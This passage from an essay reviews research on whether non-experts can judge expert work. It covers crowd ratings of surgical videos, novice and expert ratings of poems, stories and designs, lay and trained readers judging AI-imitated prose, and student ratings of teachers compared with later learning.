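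*Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (2016), a study of general surgery, compared how 203 crowd workers and six experts scored seven interns on three basic keyhole surgery exercises: moving pegs, cutting precisely and tying a knot. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.78. The experts agreed only moderately with each other (0.55), but averaging their scores removes much of the noise in individual ratings, so the crowd could still match the average fairly well. C-SATS, a company that sells crowd ratings of surgical videos, sponsored the study, and three authors who worked for the company prepared the videos and analysed the data.

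Crowd scores also correlated with expert scores in live surgery. *Crowd-sourced assessment of technical skills* (Holst, Kowalewski and colleagues, 2015) found a correlation of 0.95 when 12 surgeons of varying experience repaired the bladders of live pigs. *Measuring to Improve* (Ghani, Miller and colleagues, 2016) used 76 clips of 12 practising surgeons removing patients' prostates with a robot. The crowd's scores correlated at 0.78 with those of fellow surgeons, and the two groups agreed on who ranked lowest. However, the crowd gave all 12 surgeons between 19.2 and 20.9 points, while their peers' scores ranged from 15.8 to 21.7, so a pass mark of 18 would have failed at least one surgeon on the peers' scores but none on the crowd's.

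*Crowdsourced assessment of surgical skills* (2022) systematically reviewed 32 studies. Most found a moderate to very strong relationship between crowd and expert scores, with correlations of 0.7 to 0.95, while six found a questionable relationship or none. The review concluded that crowds can give accurate feedback in dry laboratories, simulations and live surgery. Three of its authors then took part in a test with very different results.

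### Laypeople who would trust a novice

*Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 15 surgeons removing a prostate on a virtual-reality simulator. Five were trainees who had assisted at this operation but had never performed robotic surgery, five were experienced robotic surgeons who had never performed this operation, and five performed it regularly. The graders watched the first five minutes of each of three steps.

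The 149 graders were unpaid Danish volunteers with a median age of 65. After an explanation of the anatomy and the GEARS scale, each scored ten videos, for a total of 1,490 ratings. After every video, they also said whether they would trust the doctor to perform robotic surgery on them.

| Surgeons | Freeing the bladder neck | Freeing the nerves | Joining bladder and urethra | Would trust this doctor |
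|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 17.4 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 248 of 503 (49%) |
| Experienced, but new to this operation | 16.5 | 14.9 | 17.0 | 259 of 494 (52%) |
| Experienced in this operation | 18.2 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 258 of 493 (52%) |

The volunteers trusted novices almost as often as surgeons who did the operation for a living. Assuming the ratings are independent, the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 9 percentage points. On the GEARS scale, the most experienced group scored higher than the novices on all three steps, but only the difference for the nerves was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Olsen and colleagues made nine such comparisons between pairs of groups, so one p-value that low could easily occur by chance.

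With only five surgeons per group, even a fairly good grader might have failed to separate the groups. But two specialists who graded the same videos did tell the novices from the most experienced surgeons (p = 0.02), although they could not reliably tell the middle group from either. The 25 volunteers with some health education were slightly further from the specialists' scores than the other volunteers.

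Conti, Brubaker and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourced Assessment of Ureteroscopy with Laser Lithotripsy Video Feed Does Not Correlate*, had five experts and 487 crowd workers score 30 videos of trainees breaking up kidney stones with a laser. Agreement among the experts on the overall score was below 0.001, so their average could not serve as a standard for judging the crowd. The crowd did badly against another standard, the trainees' year of training, because its scores fell as trainees advanced (a correlation of −0.44). But supervisors may have given the harder stones to senior trainees, making their work look clumsier, in which case year of training was a poor standard too.

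The experts did better in a study of one of the most difficult keyhole operations, the removal of the oesophagus. Ketel, Klarenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, cut videos of eight such operations into 64 clips. More than 30 crowd workers and two experts scored each clip on the GOALS scale. Both groups averaged 14.34 over all clips, but their agreement on individual clips was only 0.18. The experts' scores ranged from 7.5 to 19.5 and the crowd's from 12.8 to 15.6. The crowd's range was narrower partly because an average of 30 scores varies less than an average of two. But the crowd also gave average ratings to clips that the experts thought were very good or very bad.

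The same experts also watched the full operations, which lasted three and a half hours on average, and scored them on a detailed scale made for this procedure. These scores correlated at 0.76 with the experts' GOALS scores and at 0.19 with the crowd's. This comparison is biased towards the experts, because an expert who is strict on one scale will probably be strict on the other. Blood loss is a fairer test, and it also correlated more strongly with the experts' GOALS scores (−0.81) than with the crowd's (−0.39). All of these figures are very uncertain because there were only eight operations.

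More recently, Laverty, Chesnut and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the evaluators*, sent C-SATS 70 videos in which 48 surgeons removed a gallbladder or repaired a hernia with a robot. Trainees and practising surgeons got almost the same scores, 20.21 against 20.25 for gallbladders and 20.45 against 20.46 for hernias. The scores correlated with the number of operations a surgeon had done (0.65 and 0.54), but mainly because of practising surgeons with more than 50 cases. The relationship was not clear among trainees, for whom such ratings would be most useful. Laverty and colleagues did not have experts score the videos, so experts might not have separated the groups either.

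### Why the results differ

Olsen and colleagues suggest that the tasks in earlier studies were too easy. Many were basic exercises such as moving pegs, which mainly test coordination, whereas a real operation also requires planning and dealing with complications. Ketel and colleagues likewise suspect that removing an oesophagus is too technical for laypeople to assess.

Complexity cannot be the whole explanation, because crowds have also done well on real operations, including the prostate surgery in Michigan. In *Crowdsourcing Assessment of Surgeon Dissection of Renal Artery and Vein*, Powers, Boonjindasup and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of 0.82 between crowd and expert scores for 14 clips of surgeons freeing the blood vessels of a kidney. Complexity is especially hard pressed to explain the results for joining the bladder to the urethra. The Michigan crowd's scores for this step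 correlated at 0.74 with those of fellow surgeons, while the Danish volunteers gave novices and specialists nearly the same scores for it.

The range of skill also matters. Aghdasi and colleagues compared medical students with senior surgeons, and almost anyone might see that difference. Surgeons who already operate on patients are closer in skill, which lowers the correlation. But the range in the Danish study was wide enough for the specialists to tell novices from experienced surgeons, so a narrow range cannot fully explain the volunteers' poor performance. The 12 practising surgeons in Michigan were not an especially easy group to rate, either.

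The short clips are less likely to be the cause. *Medical Students Cannot Assess Robotic Surgeons Performing Radical Prostatectomy* (Olsen, Konge and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 medical students on recordings from the same simulator, both in full and cut to five minutes. The students could not reliably distinguish the skill levels in either version, although one comparison of the full videos came close to statistical significance (p = 0.053). Experienced surgeons could in both. In *Concordance Between Expert and Nonexpert Ratings of Condensed Video-Based Trainee Operative Performance* (Scully, Deal and colleagues, 2020), surgeons also gave similar ratings to full and condensed videos.

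One minute of video may be too short to judge skill, however. Kelly, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Perception of Technical Skill*, took 28 high-scoring and 28 low-scoring videos of real robotic surgery and had a crowd rate only the first minute of each. When they split the videos into a better and a worse half by the new scores, 22 of the 56 moved to the other half. Random scores would have moved about 28. The surgeons' skill may vary from minute to minute, as Kelly and colleagues suggest, or the crowd's scores may have been mostly noise because the videos covered such a narrow range of skill.

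Olsen and colleagues had also trained their two specialists, who discussed their scores for practice videos until they agreed on a standard. They point out that the experts in Michigan had no such training. Untrained experts might agree with laypeople only because both rely on the same surface cues. That is plausible, but the experts in the kidney study were trained, and they still agreed poorly with each other (0.38), while the crowd matched their average well. Nobody has yet compared trained and untrained experts on the same videos against the same crowd.

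A commercial interest could also have affected the results. Thomas Lendvay, a urologist who owned part of C-SATS, co-authored the airway study and all the other favourable studies under "Early successes" except the systematic review. He did not co-author any of the studies in which crowds failed. This doesn't make the favourable results wrong, and he did not co-author the kidney study either. But a repeat of one of the early designs by an independent team would be more informative than another study with new surgeons, a new operation and a new crowd.

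Complexity and a narrow range of skill seem to me the more important of these explanations, because both make the differences between surgeons harder for an untrained person to see.

### Smooth movement and sound decisions

*The Effect of Video Playback Speed on Surgeon Technical Skill Perception* (Kelly, Petersen and colleagues, 2019) tested how playback speed affects crowd workers' scores, using ten videos of people moving pegs. Speeding up an expert's video by 0.4 times the normal speed raised its score out of 20 by an average of 0.72 points, although the movements were the same. Novices gained only 0.24 points, presumably because the workers could still see their mistakes. Scores for depth perception and the use of both hands rose almost as much as scores for efficiency. In a separate test, workers could usually tell when a video had been sped up.

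In the later experiment with real surgery, the effect was smaller, and the lower-scoring surgeons gained more than the higher-scoring ones. At 3.6 times normal speed, the two groups looked almost equally skilled. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the speed hid minor mistakes. They did not show the altered videos to surgeons, so experts may have the same bias.

Quick, smooth movement is a reasonable cue to skill on a simple exercise. In *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills for Validation of Basic Laparoscopic Urologic Skills*, Kowalewski, Comstock and colleagues (2016) also scored 24 videos automatically, using measurements such as how far and how jerkily the instruments moved. The automatic scores agreed with five surgeons' judgements about as well as the crowd's did. On such tasks, a crowd may therefore be judging little beyond what a motion sensor can record.

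It is less clear how well these scores predict patients' outcomes. At a 2017 conference, Ghani and colleagues presented crowd scores of how well 29 Michigan surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra. According to UroToday's *Technical Skill Assessment of Surgeons Performing Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy* (2017), patients of surgeons in the top quarter were less likely than patients of those in the bottom quarter to need a catheter replaced or to return to hospital, but no less likely to lose too much blood. The comparison involved 15 surgeons, and although the researchers adjusted for known risks, the top group may have differed in other ways, such as the patients they treated.

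Other attempts to link crowd scores to outcomes have been less successful. In *Feasibility of expert and crowd-sourced review of intraoperative video for quality improvement*, Goldenberg, Nabhani and colleagues (2017) tested whether graders could tell which joins between the ureter and a new urinary channel would later narrow. Neither five experienced surgeons nor 2,142 crowd workers could, but the study used only 18 videos. In *Association of Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills and Outcomes*, Rabil, Jalfon and colleagues (2024) followed five urologists who received C-SATS scores and discussed their videos with colleagues. Two types of serious complication became less common over the year, while the crowd's scores did not change. The surgeons may have improved in ways the crowd did not see, or the complications may have fallen for some other reason.

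Some of the most important parts of an operation have little to do with dexterity. When surgeons remove a gallbladder, they can mistake the main bile duct for the small duct they mean to cut. To prevent this, they should first get what is called the critical view of safety, by clearing away enough tissue to see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder, with its lower part separated from the liver. The scale in *Surgical quality assessment of critical view of safety* gives up to two points for each of three criteria. The first is how well the surgeon has cleared the area around the ducts.

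Deal, Stefanidis and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of crowd-sourced assessment of the critical view of safety*, tested whether laypeople could learn to recognise this view. They collected 160 public videos and trimmed them to at most a minute, ending when the surgeon clipped or cut something. *Concordance between crowd workers and faculty experts* reports that both the crowd and the experts watched a tutorial. *Educating Learners How to Assess the Critical View of Safety* describes how such a tutorial had been tested on experts, laypeople and crowd workers and revised over several rounds until viewers understood it better. On 40 of the videos, which covered a wide range of dexterity, the crowd's scores for the critical view had a rank correlation of 0.89 with those of five experts.

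Both groups gave top marks for dexterity to 16 of the 40 videos, but only about two of those 16 surgeons had achieved a satisfactory critical view, which required at least 5 points. Their views averaged 3.8 points from the crowd and 3.6 from the experts. Across all 40 videos, more dexterous surgeons tended to have a better view, but among the most dexterous surgeons, dexterity was a poor indicator of safety. If the crowd had scored only movement, it would have praised surgeons who cut before it was safe, but it noticed the problem once it had a list of what to look for.

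The laypeople succeeded because surgeons had already worked out which decision mattered and how to recognise it on the screen. Laypeople did much less well when they had to judge performance as a whole. Deal, Scully and colleagues (2020), in *Crowd-Sourced and Attending Assessment of General Surgery Resident Operative Performance*, filmed 32 operations by trainees. For keyhole operations, the supervising surgeons' GOALS scores correlated strongly with ratings of overall performance (0.93), but the laypeople's scores had almost no correlation with them (−0.06). The supervisors had been in the operating room and gave their GOALS scores and overall ratings straight afterwards, so their general impression of the trainee probably influenced both.

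Other decisions are hard even for specialists to see on video. For *Identifying novel indicators of non-technical skills derived from operative video annotation*, surgical educators rated decision-making in video segments, including whether the surgeon had considered the options. The researchers let them answer "not observable", because a surgeon can consider a riskier approach and reject it without moving an instrument.

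## Novices judging poems, stories and designs

Researchers can try to compare ratings of surgeons with what later happens to their patients. A poem has no such outcome, so psychologists who study creativity usually use expert opinion as the reference standard.

### Creativity as whatever experts agree on

Many studies in this area use the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. People make something, such as a collage or a short story, and a panel of experts in the field, often about ten, then rates every piece for creativity. The experts work alone and receive no rating training, rubric or definition of creativity. They compare the pieces with one another instead of with an absolute standard. Each piece's score is the average of its ratings. The reliability of these averages usually exceeds 0.70 and can be above 0.90.

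Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, defend relying on expert judges by pointing to the Nobel Prize in chemistry, where only experts' opinions count. But under this approach, a novice who disagrees with the expert panel is wrong by definition, whatever the reason for the disagreement. Agreement among experts shows that they share a standard, but they may have learned it from the same teachers. Kaufman and colleagues accept that such standards change over time.

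The technique also yields no usable rating when experts disagree. *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Hickey in which several groups rated children's musical compositions. The three composers disagreed so much that Hickey could not use their ratings, while music teachers agreed with each other and with music theorists. Expertise alone is evidently not enough to produce a usable panel.

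### Poems and stories by the same students

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) reports a study in which 205 college students spent ten minutes writing a haiku about science fiction. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems. The two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.22.

The novices shared a standard, but it differed from the poets'. Individually they were inconsistent, and the average of any ten of them would have a reliability of about 0.58, compared with 0.83 for the ten poets. But the average of all the novices had a reliability of 0.94. Noise lowers a correlation, and the standard correction divides the correlation between the two groups, 0.22, by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This gives 0.22/√(0.83 × 0.94), or about 0.25, so the average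 ratings of even an unlimited number of such novices and poets would be only weakly correlated.

The poets also appeared to be much harsher, averaging 3.09 against the novices' 4.47. However, the novices' average for one poem was 6.88 on a scale that was supposed to end at 6, so the two groups may not have used the same scale. A difference in scale would not affect the correlation.

The same 205 students also wrote short stories, titled either "2305" or "Execution". Ten professional writers and 106 students rated these for the 2009 study, and this time the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.71, or about 0.77 after the correction for noise. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that novices judge stories better because more of them read fiction than poetry. The stories may also have been easier to tell apart, because a three-line poem gives any reader less to go on. The panels' reliabilities imply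 a correlation of about 0.55 between the ratings of two individual fiction writers, but only 0.33 between those of two individual poets.

### What partial expertise adds

Some graders know a field better than novices but have no recognised standing in it. Kaufman and colleagues asked 41 such people to rate the same stories. The ratings of twelve students of creativity research correlated with those of the professional writers at 0.91. The correlation was 0.86 for nine English teachers, 0.80 for ten future primary school teachers and 0.77 for ten students of both English and education. For random groups of ten novices, it averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76.

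Literary training does not explain this order, since the English students did no better than the future primary school teachers. The partly trained graders may have done better than the novices partly because they tried harder. They received a small payment, while the novices took part for course credit and may have rushed through the 200 stories.

Kaufman and colleagues cite a study of films in which critics' ratings correlated at only 0.43 with those of college students. Ratings by users of the film website IMDb, many of them presumably keen amateurs, correlated at 0.72 with the critics' ratings and 0.65 with the students'. In an earlier study of poetry, ratings by gifted high school students with a strong interest in writing correlated at 0.78 with those of experts.

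| Work judged | Novices and experts | Partly trained graders and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Short stories | 0.56 (ten novices), 0.71 (106 novices) | 0.77 to 0.91 |
| Poems | 0.22 | 0.78 (different poems) |
| Mousetraps, overall creativity | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The mousetrap figures come from a second experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, in which 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated pictures of five mousetraps. On overall creativity, the engineering students agreed only moderately with the engineers but almost perfectly with the psychology students (0.96), so starting an engineering degree had apparently not changed how they judged the mousetraps.

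The results differed when the graders rated separate qualities. Both groups of students agreed well with the engineers on whether a trap would do its job (correlations of 0.78 and 0.79). On novelty, the engineering students still agreed well with them (0.71), but the psychology students' correlation was close to zero. Neither group's ratings correlated with the engineers' on whether a design opened up new perspectives on the problem. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that recognising a device that works takes little training, while judging subtler qualities takes much more.

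That is plausible, but with only five mousetraps, a correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.98. The comparison between fields is also uneven, because the English teachers had taught for at least two years while the engineering students had only just started. The reference standard for the mousetraps was the engineers' opinion of a photograph, even though a mousetrap's effectiveness has an obvious test that needs no experts.

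### Recognising bad work and good work

Skilled creators might be better graders because they are better at noticing what is good, what is bad, or both. In *Are Creative People Better than Others at Recognizing Creative Work?*, Stemler and Kaufman (2020) had 142 people rate captions that experts had already identified as particularly good or bad. People who scored higher on any of three measures of creativity rated the bad captions lower than other participants did, but did not rate the good captions significantly higher.

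Students in the Hamburg algorithms course showed a similar weakness, giving high marks to wrong solutions. If, as Dunning argues, people fail to recognise ideas better than their own, skilled and less skilled graders should also differ on the best captions. But captions are short and meant for everyone, so most readers may be able to appreciate even the best ones. The result suggests that skilled graders would help such a contest more by weeding out poor entries than by choosing the winner.

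### A rubric for design critics

*Almost an Expert* (Yuan, Luther and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a rubric can make up for missing expertise in writing feedback. Fifteen design students each submitted a screen layout for displaying the weather. The critics were 36 paid online workers, 12 of whom had both a design degree and professional experience. Some of the critics, chosen at random, received a rubric of design principles from the course instructors, such as the need for a clear visual hierarchy. The students then rated the helpfulness of each critique from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

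| Critics | Average rating without rubric | Average rating with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.76 | 6.69 |
| Experts | 6.79 | 7.00 |

These averages are adjusted for the students' course grades and the critics' vocabulary. The rubric raised the novices' ratings by almost a point, and they no longer differed significantly from the experts'. However, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining difference runs from the experts being 1.5 points ahead to 0.7 points behind, so the rubric may have closed the whole gap or hardly any of it.

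Much of the improvement could be in the wording of the critiques. When critics chose a principle from the rubric, the software added the instructors' description of it to the critique. Students who received a novice's feedback were therefore partly rating their own instructors' prose, and the principles closely matched the criteria the instructors would use to grade the students. Critiques written with the rubric also had longer sentences (22 words on average, against 14), more specific vocabulary, a more positive tone and more suggestions, all of which correlated with higher ratings.

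Experts and novices differed more in how they justified their advice. Yuan and colleagues looked at the critiques that students had rated 9 or 10. About half of those by experts without a rubric included a strong justification, compared with about a fifth of those by novices with a rubric. One novice recommended darkening a white grid to create "a more natural and polished look" but did not explain why it would look better.

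A rubric can also improve judgement, by directing attention to things a novice would overlook. Laypeople with a list of what to look for could tell whether a surgeon had reached the critical view of safety, and the researchers in that study compared the laypeople's scores with experts' scores for the same videos. Yuan and colleagues did not check whether the faults that novices named were real. They relied on the opinions of students, who were less expert than some of the critics, and they point out that they did not test whether the feedback improved the designs. Their experiment shows that a rubric makes novices' feedback more welcome, which is weaker evidence than it first appears that novices can judge design.

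Rubrics still require experts, since someone has to write them. Krause, Garncarz and colleagues add in *Critique style guide* that a rubric written for one area of design may not work in another. They developed a method that instead helps critics by analysing the language of their feedback, but this could improve the wording without adding any knowledge of design.

### Lay readers and trained writers on AI prose

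Language models have made it easier to study how lay and expert taste differ, because they can produce any number of texts for both groups to compare. In 2024 Porter and Machery reported that ordinary readers preferred AI poems to those of famous poets, including Shakespeare. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), readers identified which poems were by AI only 46.6% of the time and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) describes a similar result with ten poems, where readers who didn't know the source gave the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human ones 4.18.

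*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the judgments of expert and lay readers. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. They imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words, and three AI models from 2024 did the same from the same instructions and sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then saw pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without being told which was which. They chose the better written passage and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to an original passage by the imitated author. No writer judged their own work.

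The researchers then repeated the comparison with a model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The percentages below show how often readers chose the AI passage. Those for the AI without fine-tuning are calculated from the reported odds ratios.

| Comparison | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without fine-tuning, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
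| AI without fine-tuning, closeness of style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness of style | 74% | 80% |

The trained writers and the general readers disagreed about whether the AI wrote better until it was fine-tuned, when both groups preferred its writing. The trained writers also agreed among themselves much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance, the trained writers' agreement on quality was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.67 after it, while the general readers' was about 0.1 both times.

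*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons the trained writers and 131 lay judges gave for their judgments. Lay judges praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, and called it moving or beautiful without explaining why. The trained writers discussed the narrator's perspective, imagery and syntax, and quoted the lines they meant. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, although very long sentences are a known feature of his style.

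The experts' judgments are also an imperfect standard. The experts had written the human passages, and most had similar training, so they may have favoured a style that their programmes teach. They also tended to reject passages that detection software identified as AI. The software flagged 97% of the passages from the models without fine-tuning but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Clichés, which are a fair reason to mark writing down, explained part of this tendency. But some experts may also have marked passages down just because they recognised a chatbot's style.

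In interviews after the study, many of the writers said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. One admitted looking mainly for readability, the quality that lay judges had praised.

### Mistakes or different tastes

These results could mean that novices are trying to judge the same quality as experts and getting it wrong, or that they want something else. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue for the second explanation in *The Reader is the Metric*. They took 1,471 stories that 101 readers had rated in five earlier studies, measured features such as sentence length and variety of themes, and modelled which features predicted each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups. Readability and sentence structure mattered more to one group, which was mostly laypeople, while themes, rhythm and changes of mood mattered more to the other, which was mostly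 experts.

However, the lay readers and the experts rated different stories. A feature can predict preferences only if the stories differ in it, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect the stories they rated. Even a perfect version of this analysis could not show whether novices enjoy easy prose or mistake it for good prose, because the ratings would be the same either way.

The purpose of a grade affects who should give it. Kaufman and colleagues note in the poetry study that a film studio trying to predict ticket sales might do better to ask novices than critics. People may also understand "creative" differently. In *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, raters gave pictures with recognisable content the lowest ratings for beauty and the highest for creativity. If the novices in the poetry study took creativity to mean something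 closer to beauty, they could have disagreed with the poets without misjudging the poems.

Taste is a weaker explanation for the judgements of style. Readers had the author's own passage and had to choose the closer imitation, so what they enjoyed reading should not have mattered. General readers still chose the imitation by the AI without fine-tuning half the time, while the trained writers usually chose the human's. There was no independent measure of closeness, but the general readers barely agreed with each other (0.10, against 0.58 for the trained writers), as one would expect if many of them could not see the difference.

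Readers' ratings also depend on things outside the text. In *Beauty Is Human*, telling people that poems were by named poets instead of an AI program raised ratings of the same poems by 0.81 points. Readers may reasonably care who wrote a poem, but the question was how good the poem was.

One way to separate the two readings is to teach novices what experts value and see whether they can apply it. Kaufman, Baer and Cole report that Dollinger and Shafran tried this by showing five people with a background in psychology a set of drawings with experts' ratings. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their ratings correlated with those of five artists at 0.87 for quality and 0.90 for creativity. If training caused this agreement, the novices could already see the relevant differences and only needed to learn which ones mattered. But Dollinger and Shafran had no untrained group, so the five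 might have agreed with the artists without training.

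## Students rating their teachers

Researchers can check ratings of teaching against how much the students learn, rather than against expert opinion. Nearly all colleges and universities in North America use student ratings to evaluate their teachers (Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez, 2017, *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*), and the results can affect hiring, pay and promotion. The students know much less about the subject than the teacher they rate, and usually nothing about how to teach it, but unlike the teacher's colleagues, they sit through the whole course.

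### Many sections, one examination

Researchers usually test these ratings with the multisection design. A large course has many sections, each with its own instructor but all with the same syllabus and final examination. Students rate their instructor before taking the examination. Researchers then correlate the sections' average ratings with their average examination scores. If students can tell who teaches well, the sections with the highest ratings should also have the highest scores. A course with 20 sections provides only 20 data points, however many students it has.

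Cohen combined 68 such studies in 1981 and found an average correlation of 0.43 between scores and ratings of the instructor. Reviews and handbooks for new professors have cited this result ever since as proof that students learn more from highly rated teachers.

Uttl and colleagues argue that much of the correlation came from very small studies. More than a third of Cohen's studies had ten sections or fewer, some had only five, and Cohen weighted all the studies equally. With five sections, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for 30 sections. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly report very large correlations, whatever the true correlation is. Several of Cohen's small studies did report correlations of about 0.9, which is hardly credible when both ratings and examination scores are noisy. After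 correcting for this, Uttl and colleagues got a correlation of 0.27 from Cohen's data.

Their other objection concerns students' prior ability. Universities rarely assign students to sections at random. If a section at a convenient hour attracts stronger students, they will do better in the examination, and they may rate the instructor more highly because the course is going well. Ratings and scores would then be correlated even if all the instructors taught equally well. Some researchers adjust for prior ability, for example with students' earlier grades. In a new meta-analysis of 97 studies, Uttl and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.30 in studies that did not make this adjustment and 0.12 in studies that did. When they used only the adjusted studies and corrected for small samples, their estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08, depending on the method. They conclude that students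 do not learn more from professors with higher ratings.

That conclusion is probably a little too strong. The three largest adjusted studies all come from one article on economics courses, which reported correlations of 0.04, −0.26 and −0.09. The next two largest, by other researchers, found 0.21 and 0.29. Ratings may therefore have a small positive correlation with learning in some courses, but an average as high as Cohen's looks very unlikely.

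Defenders of student ratings have relied heavily on the multisection studies, but they also point out that students are uniquely placed to observe what happens in class. Abrami and d'Apollonia argued in 1999 that academic standards that are too high or too low can harm learning, and that ratings help to identify the professors who find the right balance. Uttl and colleagues answer that a professor who adopts the standard students prefer may leave them unprepared for the next course. These defences of ratings all predate the 2017 reanalysis. Both sides agree that ratings can give professors useful feedback, but they disagree about using them to decide who gets promoted.

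### How students did in later courses

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, measured whether students could still use course material a year later, which an end-of-course exam cannot show. They studied students at the US Air Force Academy, where the rules remove most of the usual problems with measuring this.

The registrar there assigned students to sections of about 20 at random, after spreading women and recruited athletes evenly, so students could not choose or avoid a professor. Everyone in introductory calculus had the same syllabus and sat the same examination. The professors marked it together, one marking question 1 for all the students and another marking question 2, so a lenient professor could not favour their own section. Afterwards every student, including those who planned to study the humanities, had to take further courses that build on calculus,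 such as physics and aeronautics. The registrar assigned students to sections of these courses at random too.

Carrell and West first estimated how much each calculus professor raised or lowered students' marks in calculus, adjusting for the students' earlier test scores and other characteristics. They then estimated the same professor's effect on those students' marks in the later courses. The table shows the change in each estimate, in standard deviations, associated with a one-point increase in a professor's average rating.

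| What students rated | Effect on calculus marks | Effect on later marks |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-organised instruction | +0.51 | −0.46 |
| Value of the questions and problems raised | +0.70 | −0.59 |
| Instructor's knowledge of the material | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| The course as a whole | +0.49 | −0.39 |
| Amount learned | +0.59 | −0.47 |
| Instructor's effectiveness in helping them learn | +0.54 | −0.45 |

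Students gave higher ratings to professors who prepared them well for the calculus examination and lower ratings to professors whose students did well later. They also reported learning more from professors whose students went on to do worse. Ratings on the last item in the table had rank correlations of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with later results. The professor who ranked last on later results had the sixth-best ratings.

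All the professors saw the examination in advance. Carrell and West suggest that some may have taught closely to it while others covered more ground and gave students a deeper understanding. This would fit the finding that students of professors with more than three years' experience got lower marks in calculus but higher marks later. But students who did badly in calculus because of a poor professor may also have worked harder afterwards. Bad teaching would then account for some of the higher later marks, and the ratings would be a better measure of teaching than they look.

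The negative relationship is also less certain than the table suggests. When Carrell and West ranked the professors by their effects on calculus marks and on later marks, the two rankings correlated at −0.68. But the variances and covariance in their statistical model imply a correlation of about −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered all subjects, Carrell and West call ratings "poor predictors" of later achievement. The study is good evidence that high ratings fail to identify the professors whose students do better later, but weaker evidence that they identify those whose students do worse.

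Carrell and West estimate that a calculus professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' marks by only about 5% of a standard deviation. In a section of 20 students, the average mark depends far more on which students are in it than on who teaches it. By these estimates, even a perfect measure of each calculus professor's effect would correlate at only about 0.2 with the sections' average marks. For professors of the later courses, who differed more from each other, the correlation would be about 0.5. A near-zero correlation between ratings and marks in a multisection study may therefore mean that students judge teaching badly, or that the teachers had similar effects on the examination.

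### Ratings as a measure of satisfaction

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found the same conflict at Bocconi, a private university in Milan. Bocconi had randomly assigned one year's intake of students to a class for each compulsory course, and all the classes on a degree programme followed the same syllabus and had the same exam questions.

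In the 2011 draft of the study, which covered about 1,200 students and 230 classes, Braga and colleagues measured teachers' effectiveness by how well their students did in other compulsory courses from that term onwards. Teachers who were one standard deviation more effective received overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students got high marks in the course itself received higher ratings, but teachers at Bocconi usually marked their own students' papers, so some of those high marks may reflect lenient marking.

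Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days. They filled in the questionnaire before that day's lecture, and it asked about the whole course, so the weather could not have affected the teaching they were rating. Their ratings evidently depended partly on how they felt at the time.

Braga and colleagues explain these results with a model in which students rate a course by their grade minus what the effort costs them. A teacher devotes a share μ of the course to real teaching and the rest to preparing students for the test. A student who makes an effort e gets the grade

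μh(e) + (1 − μ)x,

where h(e) increases with effort and x is the grade that everyone gets from test preparation alone. The student's satisfaction is this grade minus e²/(2η), where η is the student's ability, so the same effort costs an able student less.

Suppose a teacher who only prepares students for the test gets everyone 24 points out of 30 without any effort on their part. Under a teacher who only does real teaching, an able student gets 28 with effort equivalent to 2 points. This student's satisfaction is the grade minus the effort, or 26, which is higher than the 24 from test preparation. A less able student gets 25 with effort equivalent to 3 points, for a satisfaction of 22. This student rates the real teaching lower than test preparation, even though it led to a better grade.

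The model predicts that ratings will be less misleading in classes with a larger share of able students. Braga and colleagues found that the negative relationship was only about a quarter as strong in the 25% of classes with the largest share of high scorers on the admission test. They suggest giving the best students' opinions more weight. In the model, all students know exactly how their teacher teaches, so able students' ratings are less misleading because they mind the work less, not because they are better at recognising good teaching.

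### Mistaking effort for poor learning

Students may also misjudge how much they have learned. Uttl and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust ratings, citing Kruger and Dunning's finding that weak performers overestimate themselves. But overestimation distorts the ranking of teachers only if some kinds of teaching make students feel they have learned more than other kinds do, without teaching them more.

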